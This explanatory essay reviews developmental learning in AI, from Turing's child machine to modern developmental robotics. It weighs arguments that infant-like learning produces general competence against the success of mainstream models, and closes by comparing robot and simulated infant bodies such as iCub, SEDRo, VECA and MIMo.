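# Raising artificial agents like infants and judging their progress

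## What developmental learning is and what there is to judge

Developmental learning in artificial intelligence means acquiring many skills cumulatively, starting with simple ones, as a child does, instead of training for a single task. Researchers usually give a learning program a physical or simulated robot body and let it learn by using that body, often with a person or scripted character acting as a parent. Most of them work in developmental robotics (sometimes called epigenetic robotics), which combines robotics with developmental psychology and neuroscience. They want to build more capable machines and to understand how babies learn, and many pursue both aims in the same project.

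### Turing's child machine

The idea goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the "imitation game", in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, and near the end he discussed how to write the program. He guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would write some 1.1 billion digits in fifty years (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50) if they threw nothing away, so Turing wanted a faster method.

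Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He reasoned that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education, and other experience. He hoped that the state at birth was simple and that a child's brain might resemble a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The programmer would then have a small job, and the teacher would have about as much work as with a human child. He did not expect anyone to write a good child program at the first attempt. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to go faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a likely remedy.

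Turing proposed starting with reward and punishment signals. The machine would become less likely to repeat whatever came shortly before a punishment, and more likely to repeat whatever led to a reward. But if the teacher had no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil received could not exceed the number of signals sent. Turing gave the example of a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, and would end up very sore. He therefore also wanted "unemotional" channels, such as a language in which the teacher could give orders. He had built one child machine and taught it a few things, but he admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

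Turing did not think the machine needed a body like ours. It would have no legs and perhaps no eyes, but Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, had shown that education can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. He ended by suggesting that researchers could begin with something abstract, like chess, or buy a machine the best available sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

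### The field that grew from it

Developmental roboticists chose the sense organs, and they insisted on the body far more than Turing had. *Developmental robotics* (Lungarella, Metta and colleagues, 2003) traces the field to a reaction against the view that the mind is a computer program that manipulates symbols and the body is an output device. In 1982 the psychologist Masao Toda proposed the study of "fungus eaters", simple creatures with everything they need to get by in the real world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks showed that a simple machine can behave sensibly without a detailed internal model of its surroundings, because it can always sense them again.

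*Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (Weng, McClelland and colleagues, 2001), the founding statement of developmental learning, followed a workshop at Michigan State University in 2000. It contrasts two ways of building a machine. Usually, an engineer starts from a task, designs a representation for it and programs the machine to carry it out. In the developmental approach, the engineer designs a body and a "developmental program" that is not specific to any task, switches the robot on at its "birth", and leaves people to raise it. The programmer does not know what the robot's later owners will teach it. Learning is cumulative, so a robot must learn to hold a pen before it can learn to write.

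Weng and colleagues' main example was a robot called SAIL. People pushed it along the corridors of a large building, and afterwards it could find its way through similar places using its two cameras. A human "robot-sitter" let it explore and pressed a "good" or "bad" button to encourage or discourage its actions. They gave no success rates for these skills, so SAIL shows that such a robot can be built but provides little evidence of how well the method works.

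The field soon had its own institutions. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, set up a technical committee in 2004 and launched a journal in 2009. In *Autonomous Mental Development*, the journal's editor, Zhang (2009), expected "big breakthroughs" in understanding the mind, treating brain disorders and building truly intelligent machines. In the first issue, the Osaka roboticist Minoru Asada and colleagues also published a long survey of what they called cognitive developmental robotics. The field's annual conference is now the IEEE International Conference on Development and Learning (ICDL). For its 2026 meeting in Kyoto, IEEE ICDL invited work on subjects ranging from curiosity and motor control to sensitive periods and the ethics of modelling development. Machine-learning researchers outside robotics have also joined in, and a 2022 seminar in Germany brought 18 of them together with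 19 psychologists, neuroscientists and linguists.

### The basic terms

An *agent* is a program that takes in information about its situation and chooses actions. In a simulated infant, for example, the program reads signals from the eyes and skin many times a second and sends forces to the muscles. *SEDRo* (Pothula, Mondol and colleagues, 2020), which presents a virtual nursery for such an infant, points out that the agent is, strictly speaking, only the brain, and that the body is part of the world the brain has to learn to operate. It compares a newborn's problem to facing a million unlabelled buttons and a million unlabelled lights and having to work out which buttons affect which lights.

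An *embodied agent* is one that senses and acts through a body. Lungarella and colleagues also use *embodiment* for a stronger claim, that the body plays an integral role in how human cognition arises because it mediates perception and affects behaviour. For example, it may be hard to tell from a single photograph where a white cup ends and a white tablecloth begins. An agent that can move its head or push the cup can find the edge by seeing the two surfaces move relative to each other.

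*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. SAIL's buttons fit this definition if "good" counts as +1 and "bad" as −1. An *intrinsic reward* is one that the agent computes for itself instead of receiving it for a task. Suppose an agent shakes a rattle and tries to predict the sound, and its prediction error falls from 0.8 on one try to 0.5 on the next. A rule that rewards improvement gives it 0.3, without anyone having defined a rattle task. Once the agent predicts the sound perfectly, the rattle gives no more reward, and the agent has reason to try another object. Pothula and colleagues also apply the idea to hunger. Their environment provides only the amount of food in the infant's stomach, and the agent has to turn that number into a reward or a penalty. Many researchers would instead call hunger a bodily drive and reserve "intrinsic" for novelty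 and learning.

A *curriculum* is the order in which experiences or abilities become available to the learner. For example, the infant in that nursery is near-sighted for its first three months, and its muscles are at first too weak to crawl or stand.

A *milestone* is an observable ability that most children show by a known age. Babies past four months, for example, treat a rod moving behind a box as one rod, whereas babies under three months respond as though the two visible ends were separate objects. A *benchmark* is a shared test with fixed scoring, so that different teams can compare results. For IEEE ICDL's *BabyBench Competition* (2025), the organisers supplied a simulated infant, its world and the scoring, and entrants wrote only the learning algorithm. Entrants tried to make the simulated infant touch its own body and look at its own hands, as real infants do within their first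 months.

### How today's leading models learn

Almost none of this describes the best-known AI systems. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, the company first trained the model, released in November 2025, on a very large collection of web documents, text, code, images, audio and video. It then trained the model further with examples of instructions, reinforcement learning and data on which answers people prefer. Anthropic says it trained Claude Fable 5.1, from 2026, on public information from the internet, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, then trained it further to make it an assistant. Google DeepMind also makes models for robots, but it publishes them as a separate line.

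Such a model starts from a record of what people, mostly adults, have already written, photographed, filmed or demonstrated. Rehg, Oudeyer and colleagues note in *Developmental Machine Learning*, their report on the 2022 seminar, that children instead choose what to learn and from which examples, and learn from a continuous stream of experience without storing and curating a large dataset. Stefik and Price (2024) add in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* that mainstream developers aim straight for adult-level abilities and skip the simpler ones beneath them. Mainstream and developmental researchers both use reinforcement learning, so it does not distinguish the two approaches. Turing's legless pupil, which learned from language and reward signals, arguably has as much in common with a chatbot as with a robot baby.

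So far the recorded-data route has gone much further. Stefik and Price, who favour the developmental approach, conceded in 2024 that its systems did not surpass pre-toddler children. The most broadly capable systems of late 2026 all began with large stores of recorded data. Whether infant-like learning is worth pursuing therefore depends on what one hopes to get from it.

### Three claims that often travel together

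Advocates of infant-like learning make three different claims, sometimes in the same paragraph. The scientific claim is that an agent that learns this way is a good model of a baby. The efficiency claim is that this kind of learning produces capable machines with few resources. The generality claim, the most ambitious, is that it is the way to achieve broad competence. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false.

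The scientific claim needs evidence that the agent resembles real infants, including in what they cannot do. In the rod-and-box test, an agent that saw one rod from its first hour would outperform newborns, which would make it a worse model of them. The ICDL organisers offer a BabyBot Challenge Award for computational models of development, and its criteria are a fair summary of what to ask for: the model should represent a specific experimental finding, reproduce it with few assumptions, make the mechanism clear and yield new insights or predictions. A new prediction carries more weight than a good fit, because a modeller can adjust a program until it matches known results, whereas a prediction can fail when somebody tests it on babies.

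Weaker evidence shows only that a proposed mechanism could work. At the 2022 seminar, the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux described programs that learn from raw speech, which he offers as proof that infants could start learning language mainly by picking up regularities in what they hear. Such a program may still learn quite differently from a baby, so he also compares the programs' learning curves with those of infants. Other uses of machine learning in child research involve no claim about babies. At the same seminar, Abdellah Fourtassi distinguished machine learning "as a tool", such as software that labels children's behaviour in recordings, from machine learning "as a model", which is meant to mimic the child.

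Robots can help scientists study development and behaviour even if they have no practical use. Lungarella and colleagues point out that a researcher can damage a robot's senses or artificial nervous system and watch how its development changes, without the ethical objections to doing this to an infant. Oudeyer (2010), in *On the Impact of Robotics in Behavioral and Cognitive Sciences*, goes further and argues that building robots can change how scientists think about animal and human behaviour.

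Efficiency can mean saving engineers' work, data, computing or the time of human caregivers. Weng and colleagues argued that the principles of development are simpler than the world, so a programmer who writes them down has less to do than one who must study every task. Pothula and colleagues make a related point about rewards, which become much harder to design as the number of tasks grows. Both arguments concern engineers' work. A robot that needs someone to press its buttons all day for a year may use little data but still take up a great deal of a caregiver's time.

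A controlled comparison would support the claim if it gave two learners the same budget and the same final test but left the infant-like ingredient out of one. Some evidence of roughly this kind exists for single ingredients. The computer scientist David Crandall, working with Chen Yu and Linda Smith, studied what children see as they handle objects, gave the training images of ordinary vision programs similar properties, and found that accuracy improved. This is a reason to copy a child's viewpoint, but not to raise a robot. The BabyLM language-modelling contest, part of ACL's *The 2nd BabyLM Workshop*, is about learning from less data and requires neither a body nor a caregiver.

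The generality claim has a modest version and a stronger one, which advocates do not always distinguish. The modest version is that infant-like learning would lead to broad competence. To support it, a team would have to test one agent with one learning mechanism on tasks it never trained on, in areas as different as movement, objects, other people and language. Ten robots with one skill each would not be enough because, as Pothula and colleagues explain, a solution that works for a single task may be too closely fitted to it, and solutions from different areas do not simply add up.

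The strong version of the claim is that no method other than developmental learning will work. Weng and colleagues came close to this when they endorsed the view that machines need autonomous mental development to be truly intelligent. Positive results from robot infants could never establish the claim, because it is about every other method. One broadly competent system built another way would refute it. The range of today's models already counts heavily against it for abilities that need no body, but the question is more open for physical skill.

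Confusion usually arises over milestones. When a team reports that its agent "performs like a four-month-old" on the rod test, the result is relevant to the scientific claim if the agent also failed the test earlier, as younger babies do. The result is not relevant to efficiency without a budget and a rival method for comparison, and it covers only one task, which is limited evidence of generality.

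Building such an agent, or checking another team's account of one, starts with the reasons for expecting infant-like learning to produce general competence, because those reasons determine which features of infancy are worth copying. The next step is to choose a body and a world, a caregiver, the order of experience and the rewards for curiosity, and to decide whether recordings made from a baby's point of view could replace interaction. Milestones can be chosen only after the body, since an agent without fingers cannot grasp. Measurement then involves testing an agent that cannot speak, scoring it against children of known ages, and checking whether the score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. These steps must come before any judgment of how much support each of the three claims has.

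## Why learning like an infant might produce general competence

Advocates of infant-like learning give six main arguments that it should produce broad competence. Each argument supports copying a different feature of infancy, so anyone building an agent has to know which ones hold.

### Infancy already works for people

People acquire general competence from the experience of infancy and childhood, so that experience must contain enough to learn it from. An artificial agent given the same experience should therefore have everything it needs from its environment. Pothula and colleagues in Deokgun Park's group at the University of Texas at Arlington give this as a reason to build a virtual nursery. The designer of an invented game world cannot be sure that it contains enough to support human-level intelligence, but we know a nursery does because human infants develop in one.

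The weak step in the argument is generalising from people to any learner. A cat raised in the same living room as a baby hears much of the same talk but never learns to speak. Infant experience is enough for a learner with a human brain, and evolution shaped that brain long before its first experience. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) stress in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that no animal starts life with a randomly connected network. Animals inherit a nervous system typical of their species and a programme for its growth, which includes periods when a skill is especially easy to learn and eyesight that sharpens gradually. In MIT's *what children can teach us about building better ai*, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum likewise says that people are "intelligent from the start", first at simple things and then at more complex ones.

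Dupoux and colleagues propose imitating evolution as well as infancy, and their scheme gives an idea of how much the existence argument leaves out. A set of numbers, φ, serves as a genome. It fixes the starting state of a part that learns by observing (A), a part that learns by acting (B) and a controller (M) that decides when each of them learns. The agent then lives a simulated life, during which A and B change and M stays the same. At the end, a fitness function L scores the whole life, and an outer search looks for the φ with the best score. Each life gives this search one data point. Dupoux and colleagues expect the search to need millions of lives, each with millions of data points, for a total of at least a trillion. They think fully autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away.

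Engineers could instead write the starting structure by hand, or start the agent off with a model that has already learned from recordings. Either method weakens the argument, since the agent's competence would no longer come from infant experience alone. Even if raising an agent like an infant works, it need not be the only way, or a quick and easy one. Raising a human takes about twenty years and a great deal of adult attention.

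### One learning mechanism for many skills

A model *overfits* when it learns the quirks of its training examples instead of the pattern behind them. Pothula and colleagues apply this idea to the search for learning methods. A method built for one task can succeed by exploiting that task's quirks, such as a tidy dataset or a carefully designed reward. A method that has to work for vision, movement, language and social life cannot rely on quirks found in only one of them. Pothula and colleagues conclude that researchers should force one learning mechanism to handle many skills, as Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI and cognitive psychology, had urged in his "unified theories of cognition".

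Image-recognition networks are a precedent for the idea that limiting what a system can learn can help it handle new cases. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in a picture, so it cannot memorise a separate rule for the top left corner, and this makes it better at recognising new pictures.

Stefik and Price use an ordinary scene to show why skills need to work together. A toddler called Macer is building a tower of blocks when his father walks to a closet with his arms full of wrapped presents. Macer gets up, opens the door and holds it. To do this, he has to see that his father has a plan, that his father needs a free hand to carry it out, that freeing a hand would mean dropping presents, and that he could open the door himself. Separate programs for walking, seeing and talking would not produce this behaviour unless something connected them.

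The argument is a good case for breadth, but it applies to any sufficiently varied set of tasks, not just an infant's. A large language model, for example, gains broad competence by learning to continue recipes, contracts and computer code with one network, without being raised like an infant.

A shared mechanism can also overfit. If a team runs its agent through twenty nursery tests and changes the learning program after each failure, the program can end up fitted to those twenty tests. The team would find this out only by testing the agent on tasks held back from development.

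Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist and philosopher at Berkeley, doubts that there is one general ability. In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, an October 2025 Conversations with Tyler interview, she said that children have several abilities that are in tension with each other, such as exploring the world and pursuing a particular goal efficiently. If she is right, a single mechanism has to compromise or switch between modes. Dupoux and colleagues chose switching, which their controller handles.

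### Learners who act get the data they need

The experience that would teach a learner most depends on what it already knows. A learner that can act can seek out that experience, while a passive one has to take what comes. Acting also helps separate cause from coincidence, because the learner can change one thing and watch what follows. So, the argument goes, an agent that controls its own body should learn more in the same amount of time. The developmental psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser made exploration one of their "six lessons from babies" in 2005. The others were to use several senses, develop in steps, have a body, live among other people and learn a language.

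Gopnik describes her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He got hardly any of it into his mouth, but he banged it, picked it up and turned it over. She regards this as experimenting, and suspects that babies' experiments are much more systematic than they look. She would like to test this hypothesis with cameras on babies' heads. Infants who cannot yet handle a spoon can still choose where to look. In *The Goldilocks Effect* (2012), they paid most attention to sequences of events that were neither too simple nor too complex.

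In the best-known experiment on the subject, Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked and pulled the other around, so both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten caused the changes in what they saw. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a surface with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent deep drop on the other. The active kittens told the two sides apart, but the passive kittens showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that animals need to move themselves to develop visual skills.

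*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reviews later studies of the carousel result. Hein and colleagues had each kitten see with one eye while it moved itself and with the other while it rode passively. Each kitten then passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed with the second, so general timidity could not explain the failure. But other researchers had trouble replicating the carousel result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Kittens that paid more attention to their surroundings could judge depth without having walked through those surroundings. Walk's group concluded that the passive kittens in the carousel had probably been inattentive.

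Bermejo and colleagues distinguish three claims: that activity merely helps learning, that it is a necessary cause of learning, and that it is part of what learning is. Walk's results with kittens suggest that walking, at least, is not necessary. Bermejo and colleagues also point out that activity has degrees, since an animal can start, control or monitor a movement, and experiments often vary several of these at once.

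Acting can even interfere with learning. In *Word learning from a tablet app* (2020), 30-month-olds in Germany and Malaysia learned new words either actively or passively. The passive group looked longer at the named objects during learning and later recognised the words more accurately. Using a touchscreen may leave toddlers with less attention for the words. Overall, this evidence is a good reason to let an artificial agent influence what it sees, but a weaker reason to require it to walk.

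### A lot about a few things first

Two-year-olds are very good at learning names for things. A child who hears the word "tractor" while watching a green one work in a field will then recognise red tractors, antique tractors and ride-on mowers as tractors, but not backhoes or trucks. Smith and Slone (2017), in *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, attribute this ability to the narrow range of things babies see beforehand.

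Their evidence comes from cameras on babies' heads. Before three months of age, faces are in view for more than 15 minutes of every hour, usually within two feet. Near the first birthday this falls to about 6 minutes, and one- and two-year-olds mostly see other people's hands, which are holding or moving an object in over 85% of the images that show hands. Throughout the first year, the three most familiar people account for about 80% of the faces babies see. Objects are also unevenly distributed. Across 147 mealtimes of babies aged 8 to 10 months, a few kinds of object appeared constantly and most were rare.

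Smith and Slone argue that a baby who sees one cup for a long time, from many angles and in changing light, can learn which changes in appearance to ignore when recognizing it. That knowledge would also apply to objects the baby has hardly ever seen. They conclude that mastering a few things first prepares a learner to pick up many others quickly, and that machines might benefit from learning in the same order.

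Studies of newborn chicks and young children offer some support. Chicks that had seen only one object, which moved and turned, recognised it from new angles and could also recognise new objects, provided the movement was slow and smooth. Intensive play with objects grouped by shape led one-and-a-half-year-olds to develop a "shape bias" (the habit of extending a new name to things of the same shape) earlier, and their vocabularies grew faster.

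But almost all babies see a few things often and most things rarely, so the camera recordings cannot show whether this pattern causes the later skill or merely comes before it. The training study does show cause and effect, but it tested practice with well-chosen categories, which is not quite the same as long exposure to a few objects. Smith and Slone acknowledge that chicks have very different brains from ours. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* reports that starting with simpler input, in this case blurred pictures, helped one neural network.

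Smith and Slone wrote in 2017 that machine vision had no counterpart to the two-year-old's leap and needed many examples of each new category. Large language models can now learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, but they acquire this ability in a different way from infants. It seems to appear only after training on very large amounts of data, according to *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023). That training teaches the models a little about a very large number of things, which is close to the opposite of a baby's experience.

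### Words tied to things and actions

Knowing the word "push" seems to involve knowing what a push feels like and what it does to a cup. Someone who has only read about pushing knows how the word relates to other words, but may not know what a push feels like or does. If that is right, a learner needs senses and a body to understand language fully, and will make odd mistakes without them.

Stefik and Price illustrate the problem with a story from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. Her student Andrej Karpathy showed her a program that captioned photographs, and it described one as a man riding a horse down a street. The caption was nearly right, but the man and the horse were made of bronze. Stefik and Price point out that people grow up with toy animals, ponies and statues, and know that a real horse does not stand still on a pedestal.

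In *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2026) taught a simulated robot words for its own actions. The robot resembled a small truck crane, with two wheels, a two-jointed arm, 16 touch sensors and a camera of 16 by 16 pixels. It heard commands such as "push left the red pillar", built from six verbs, six colours and five shapes, and trained on 60 of the 180 possible combinations. Whenever it achieved any goal, a tutor's voice named what it had just done. Having learned these 17 vocabulary items, the robot eventually succeeded 85.1% of the time on the 120 commands it had never trained on.

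The team also ran the robot without a curiosity reward. It succeeded on only 41% of new commands after the same amount of training, but on 80.8% after twice as much. Here curiosity made learning much faster but was not necessary for it. The experiment shows that a body can be a source of meaning for words, but not that a learner without a body would fail. Tinker and colleagues also acknowledge that their model has none of the social life or inborn biases that help children learn language.

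Some grounding also seems possible without action. Scientific American reported on a model that learned only from video and sound recorded by a camera on one baby's head. It picked the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Leading models also no longer train on text alone, so an argument against text-only training does not apply to them, although they still have no experience of pushing objects.

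### Children need far less data

Children become fluent after hearing a tiny fraction of the language used to train a language model. Advocates infer that children learn more efficiently, and that a machine using the same method would need far less data. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, made the estimates below by extrapolating from samples of what children hear. The figures for machines are in *tokens*, which include punctuation and parts of words, so the comparison is rough.

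| Learner | Language received |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old, sparse language at home | 6 million words |
| Five-year-old, rich language at home | 60 million words |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million words |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 500 billion tokens |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 1 trillion tokens |
| An unnamed industry model, from a leak | 3.6 trillion tokens |

By these figures, GPT-3 received between about 8,000 and 80,000 times as much language as a five-year-old, and over a thousand times as much as the keen reader. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* reports that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At Frank's upper estimate of 12 million words a year, that comes to about 1.1 trillion words, so the two comparisons agree.

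Frank still held this view in August 2026. According to Sina's *研究发现婴儿语言学习能力远胜AI聊天机器人，学习效率也大幅领先* (2026), a Chinese summary of an MIT Technology Review article, he said that toddlers begin to produce clear sentences after about 10 to 30 million words. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, would produce only gibberish after training on 30 million words.

Frank suggests three causes of this gap, which may all contribute: evolution prepared the human brain, children connect words with what they see and touch, and much of the language they hear comes from people who are talking with them. If evolution explains most of the gap, an infant's experience will do little for a program that lacks an infant's brain. If the senses matter most, the agent needs a good body, and if conversation matters most, it needs a good caregiver.

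Part of the gap may also come from the tests. Researchers give language models hard reasoning problems, while they give children simple tasks with plenty of support. Frank expects a gap to remain even with equal tests, because adults pass most of the models' tests after exposure to far less language. But a word count leaves out everything else a child has seen, heard and touched. It also leaves out the wider knowledge a model gains from the extra data, such as the law, chemistry and many languages that a model trained on a trillion tokens knows and a five-year-old doesn't.

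There is some evidence that the kind of language a model learns from matters. Small models became surprisingly competent after training on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories in a restricted vocabulary. But a large language model wrote those stories, so part of the reduction in data depends on the huge dataset used to train that model.

Caroline Rowland, who co-authored the research behind the 92,000-year figure, concludes in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* that engineers may need to redesign language-learning machines from the ground up. That makes sense for someone who wants machines to learn as efficiently as children, but a developer who has trillions of words and wants the most capable model has less reason to do so.

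### Broad competence without an infancy

The main difficulty for all six arguments is the success of mainstream models, which learned to read and write without first learning to crawl or grasp. When Stefik and Price compared the approaches in 2023 and 2024, they could still describe generative AI as helpful on average but prone to strange mistakes, which they attributed to its lack of experience in the world. But they also listed nonverbal communication, speech, reading and writing as abilities that developmental systems had yet to acquire.

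Gopnik argues that these models are a "cultural technology", like writing, print or libraries, through which people get information from other people, and that they are not minds. In a talk that the John Templeton Foundation reported, she compared them to the soup in a folktale, which travellers claim to make from stones while the villagers add the carrots, onions and chicken. In her view, children both imitate and discover. She called four-year-olds "incredibly good" at thinking of something new, and large models terrible at it.

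Tyler Cowen, the economist who interviewed Gopnik in 2025, objected that newer reasoning models could already prove theorems and make small discoveries. Gopnik replied that such models reproduce patterns in the steps people have written down. She said she would be impressed by systems that designed experiments and found out something that nobody around them knew. Cowen thought AI was already doing that in biology.

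Cowen has the stronger argument on mathematics. A theorem can be new even if the model that proved it learned its methods from people, as human mathematicians also do. Researchers who stress what children do better also recognise the models' progress. According to Sina, in August 2026 Frank called the industry's recent progress astonishing, but complained that it takes nearly all of recorded human knowledge to reproduce what a child achieves in a living room in about a year.

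Gopnik still contrasts children with AI in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026). Her case is strongest for the physical world. Asked after the Templeton talk what would change her mind, she described a system that explored the external world by itself and revised its beliefs based on what it found. She said that would be closer to the intelligence of a two-year-old. Proving a theorem does not meet that test because it does not require exploring the external world.

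Dupoux and colleagues make a related complaint about how models learn. Once a company releases a model, they write, it learns "essentially nothing", and human experts have to collect new data and train it again. They know that researchers are adding ways for models to adapt during use, but they consider these minor variations on a rigid system. A child, by contrast, learns a whole language in the course of everyday life. A model can know a great deal about many subjects and still be unable to learn a new task as a child would, and the case for infancy is stronger for this ability to learn than for broad knowledge. Even so, Dupoux and colleagues want to take inspiration from natural intelligence without being bound to copy it.

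The gap is clearest in robotics. Dupoux and colleagues reported in March 2026 that robots could not yet learn a skill just by watching people do it. They still depended on *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot's movements to provide examples, and this limited how many skills they could learn and how quickly and nimbly they moved. Training on videos of people reduced the need for teleoperation but did not remove it. Rewards for curiosity had worked in video games but had seen only limited use on robots. Developmental robots have no lead here either, since Tinker's agent was a simulated robot with two wheels and an arm with two joints. Some progress in robotics comes from mainstream models, which learn from large collections of images and text and then help guide a robot's movements.

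### Observations that would count against each argument

Researchers could test most of these arguments on artificial agents more cleanly than on babies, because they can copy an agent exactly and control everything it experiences.

- The existence argument would lose its practical force if agents in a faithful nursery succeeded only when engineers gave them a great deal of starting structure, and did just as well with that structure in a world nothing like a nursery.
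- The case for one shared mechanism would suffer if an agent with separate learning methods for movement, vision and language beat a single-mechanism agent on held-out tasks in all three areas, with the same computing budget.
- For learning by acting, a team could repeat the carousel experiment in software. One agent would explore while an identical agent received a recording of everything the first one sensed. If the second did as well on held-out tasks, control over the data would not matter much.
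- Smith and Slone's claim about narrow early experience would be in trouble if a learner that saw thousands of objects equally often from the start could generalise from a single example as well as one that had first mastered a few, after the same number of images.
- Grounding would look unnecessary if a model that had learned only from text could take control of a body and follow new commands after as little practice as an agent that had learned its words through action.
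- The data argument would fail as a case for infancy if a program reached a five-year-old's command of language from 60 million words or fewer, on the same tests as the child, without a body or a caregiver and with its training text in random order.

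## Choosing a body and a world for the agent

An agent needs a body before it can have any experience, and the body can be a physical robot or a simulated infant. *MIMo* (Mattern, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulated infant of that name and compares the two options. A robot acts in the real world, so researchers don't have to check whether its physics is accurate. But humanoid robots are expensive, slow to work with and easily damaged, and engineers cannot yet give them skin as sensitive as ours. A simulation only approximates physics, but other teams can repeat an experiment exactly. The software version of the kitten carousel, for example, needs two identical agents, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but very hard with robots.

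### Physical robots

SAIL learned its way around a real building with people beside it. Since then, the field's standard robot has been iCub, which came from a five-year project funded by the European Union. According to Natale, Bartolozzi and colleagues in *iCub* (2017), the robot's designers copied the proportions of a three-year-old and built the arms and legs for crawling. Each hand has 19 joints but only nine motors, so the ring and little fingers move together. Recent versions have 4,488 pressure sensors under the skin. At 104 cm and 22 kg, iCub is about the size of a five-year-old, according to *Prescient teleoperation of humanoid robots* (2021). Its successor is even further from an infant's size, at 125 cm and 52 kg, according to *iCub3 Avatar System* (2022).

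The Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia's *product catalog* lists indicative prices of 250,000 euros for a whole iCub, 200,000 for the upper body and 40,000 for the head alone. iCub Tech, the unit that builds the robots, has delivered more than 50 to laboratories around the world. Owners also have to deal with faults. In the first version, a neck motor sometimes overheated, and looseness in the eye mechanism caused large errors in locating objects. Engineers later redesigned the head to fix these problems.

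*ToddlerBot* (2025) presents a much cheaper robot, an open-source humanoid with 3D-printed parts that is 56 cm tall, weighs 3.4 kg and has a total cost under 6,000 dollars. *Teaching Reinforcement Learning and Humanoid Robotics to High-School Students* (2026) treats that figure as the price of the parts, with fabrication, repairs and computing costing extra. ToddlerBot is the size of a young baby, but its designers built it for walking and handling objects, not as a model of infancy.

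The best reason to buy a robot is that people can interact with it without special equipment. With iCub, a teacher holds up an object and names it. The robot uses distance to separate the object from the background and trains on the images. In a simulator, a person has to use virtual reality or appear as a recording. Pothula and colleagues suggest comparing many learning programs in simulation first, so that only a few candidates need the expensive robot and people to look after it.

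Simulators also save some time. On an ordinary PC, MIMo's default settings took 0.69 seconds of computing for each simulated second, or 1.44 times real-time speed. At that speed, a simulated year takes about eight months on one machine. Larger savings come from switching off senses that an experiment does not need and running many copies at once.

### Three simulated infants

Three simulators cover most of what a builder might want. SEDRo, by Pothula and colleagues, is a virtual nursery. Park, Oh and Lee (2022) presented *VECA*, a toolkit for building tasks around a virtual toddler, and also used it for a virtual version of a standard infant test. MIMo began as a model of an 18-month-old, and *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (López, Lenz and colleagues, 2025) gave it a body that changes with age.

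| | SEDRo | VECA | MIMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the body | Womb to 12 months | Toddler | Birth to 24 months |
| Movement | 53 motors | 47 bones, 82 joint axes | 44 joint axes with mitten hands, 88 with five fingers |
| Touch | 2,110 sensors | 3,296 sensor values | Thousands of sensors, adjustable |
| Vision | Two eyes, central and peripheral | Two eyes | Two eyes |
| Other senses | Acceleration, gravity, body position | Spatial sound, body position | Balance, body position |

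SEDRo runs at 100 steps a second, and at each step the agent reads its senses and sends a force to each motor. Each eye produces a sharp image of the central 8 degrees of its view and a coarser one covering 100 degrees. To see anything clearly, the agent has to set its eyes' vertical angle, horizontal angle and focal length. The touch sensors are dense on the face, lips and hands, but they register only contact, not pressure. The environment also has a mother character, which mostly follows a schedule. SEDRo was unfinished when Pothula and colleagues described it.

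VECA simulates hearing in the most detail of the three. A sound from the left reaches the left ear earlier and louder, and the head and torso alter its frequencies differently depending on its direction. Park and colleagues reproduced these effects with recordings made through a dummy head, so the agent can locate a sound without seeing its source.

VECA's touch sensors respond to the bending of a soft skin. If the skin over a sensor moves by a distance *s*, out of a possible maximum *s*max, the signal is

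min(1, *s*/*s*max) × e^(−λ*t*),

where *t* is the number of frames since the touch began and λ sets how fast the sensation fades. Any signal below a threshold counts as zero. For example, if a block presses the skin to 30% of its maximum, the signal starts at 0.3. With λ = 0.1, it falls to 0.11 after 10 frames. After 20 it would be 0.04, which is under the 0.05 threshold Park and colleagues used, so the agent would no longer feel the block. But they set λ to zero in their own experiments, so touch did not fade at all. They also left off the filters that imitate a baby's blurred, weakly coloured vision. Anyone judging a claim about an infant-like agent should check which of the simulator's features were actually on.

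MIMo's body consists of simple rigid shapes, with a sphere for the head and rounded cylinders for the limbs. It senses the angle, speed and force of each joint, and a motion sensor in the head provides its sense of balance. Rigid shapes touch only at points, so to imitate soft skin, MIMo spreads the force of each contact over nearby sensors, with less for those further away.

Users can move MIMo by setting its joint angles directly, driving each joint with a motor and spring, or giving each joint a pair of opposing muscles. The muscles take more computing, but they can vary their stiffness as ours do, which the motor version cannot. Mattern and colleagues dropped a ball on MIMo's outstretched arm and found that the arm gave way less when both muscles were tense.

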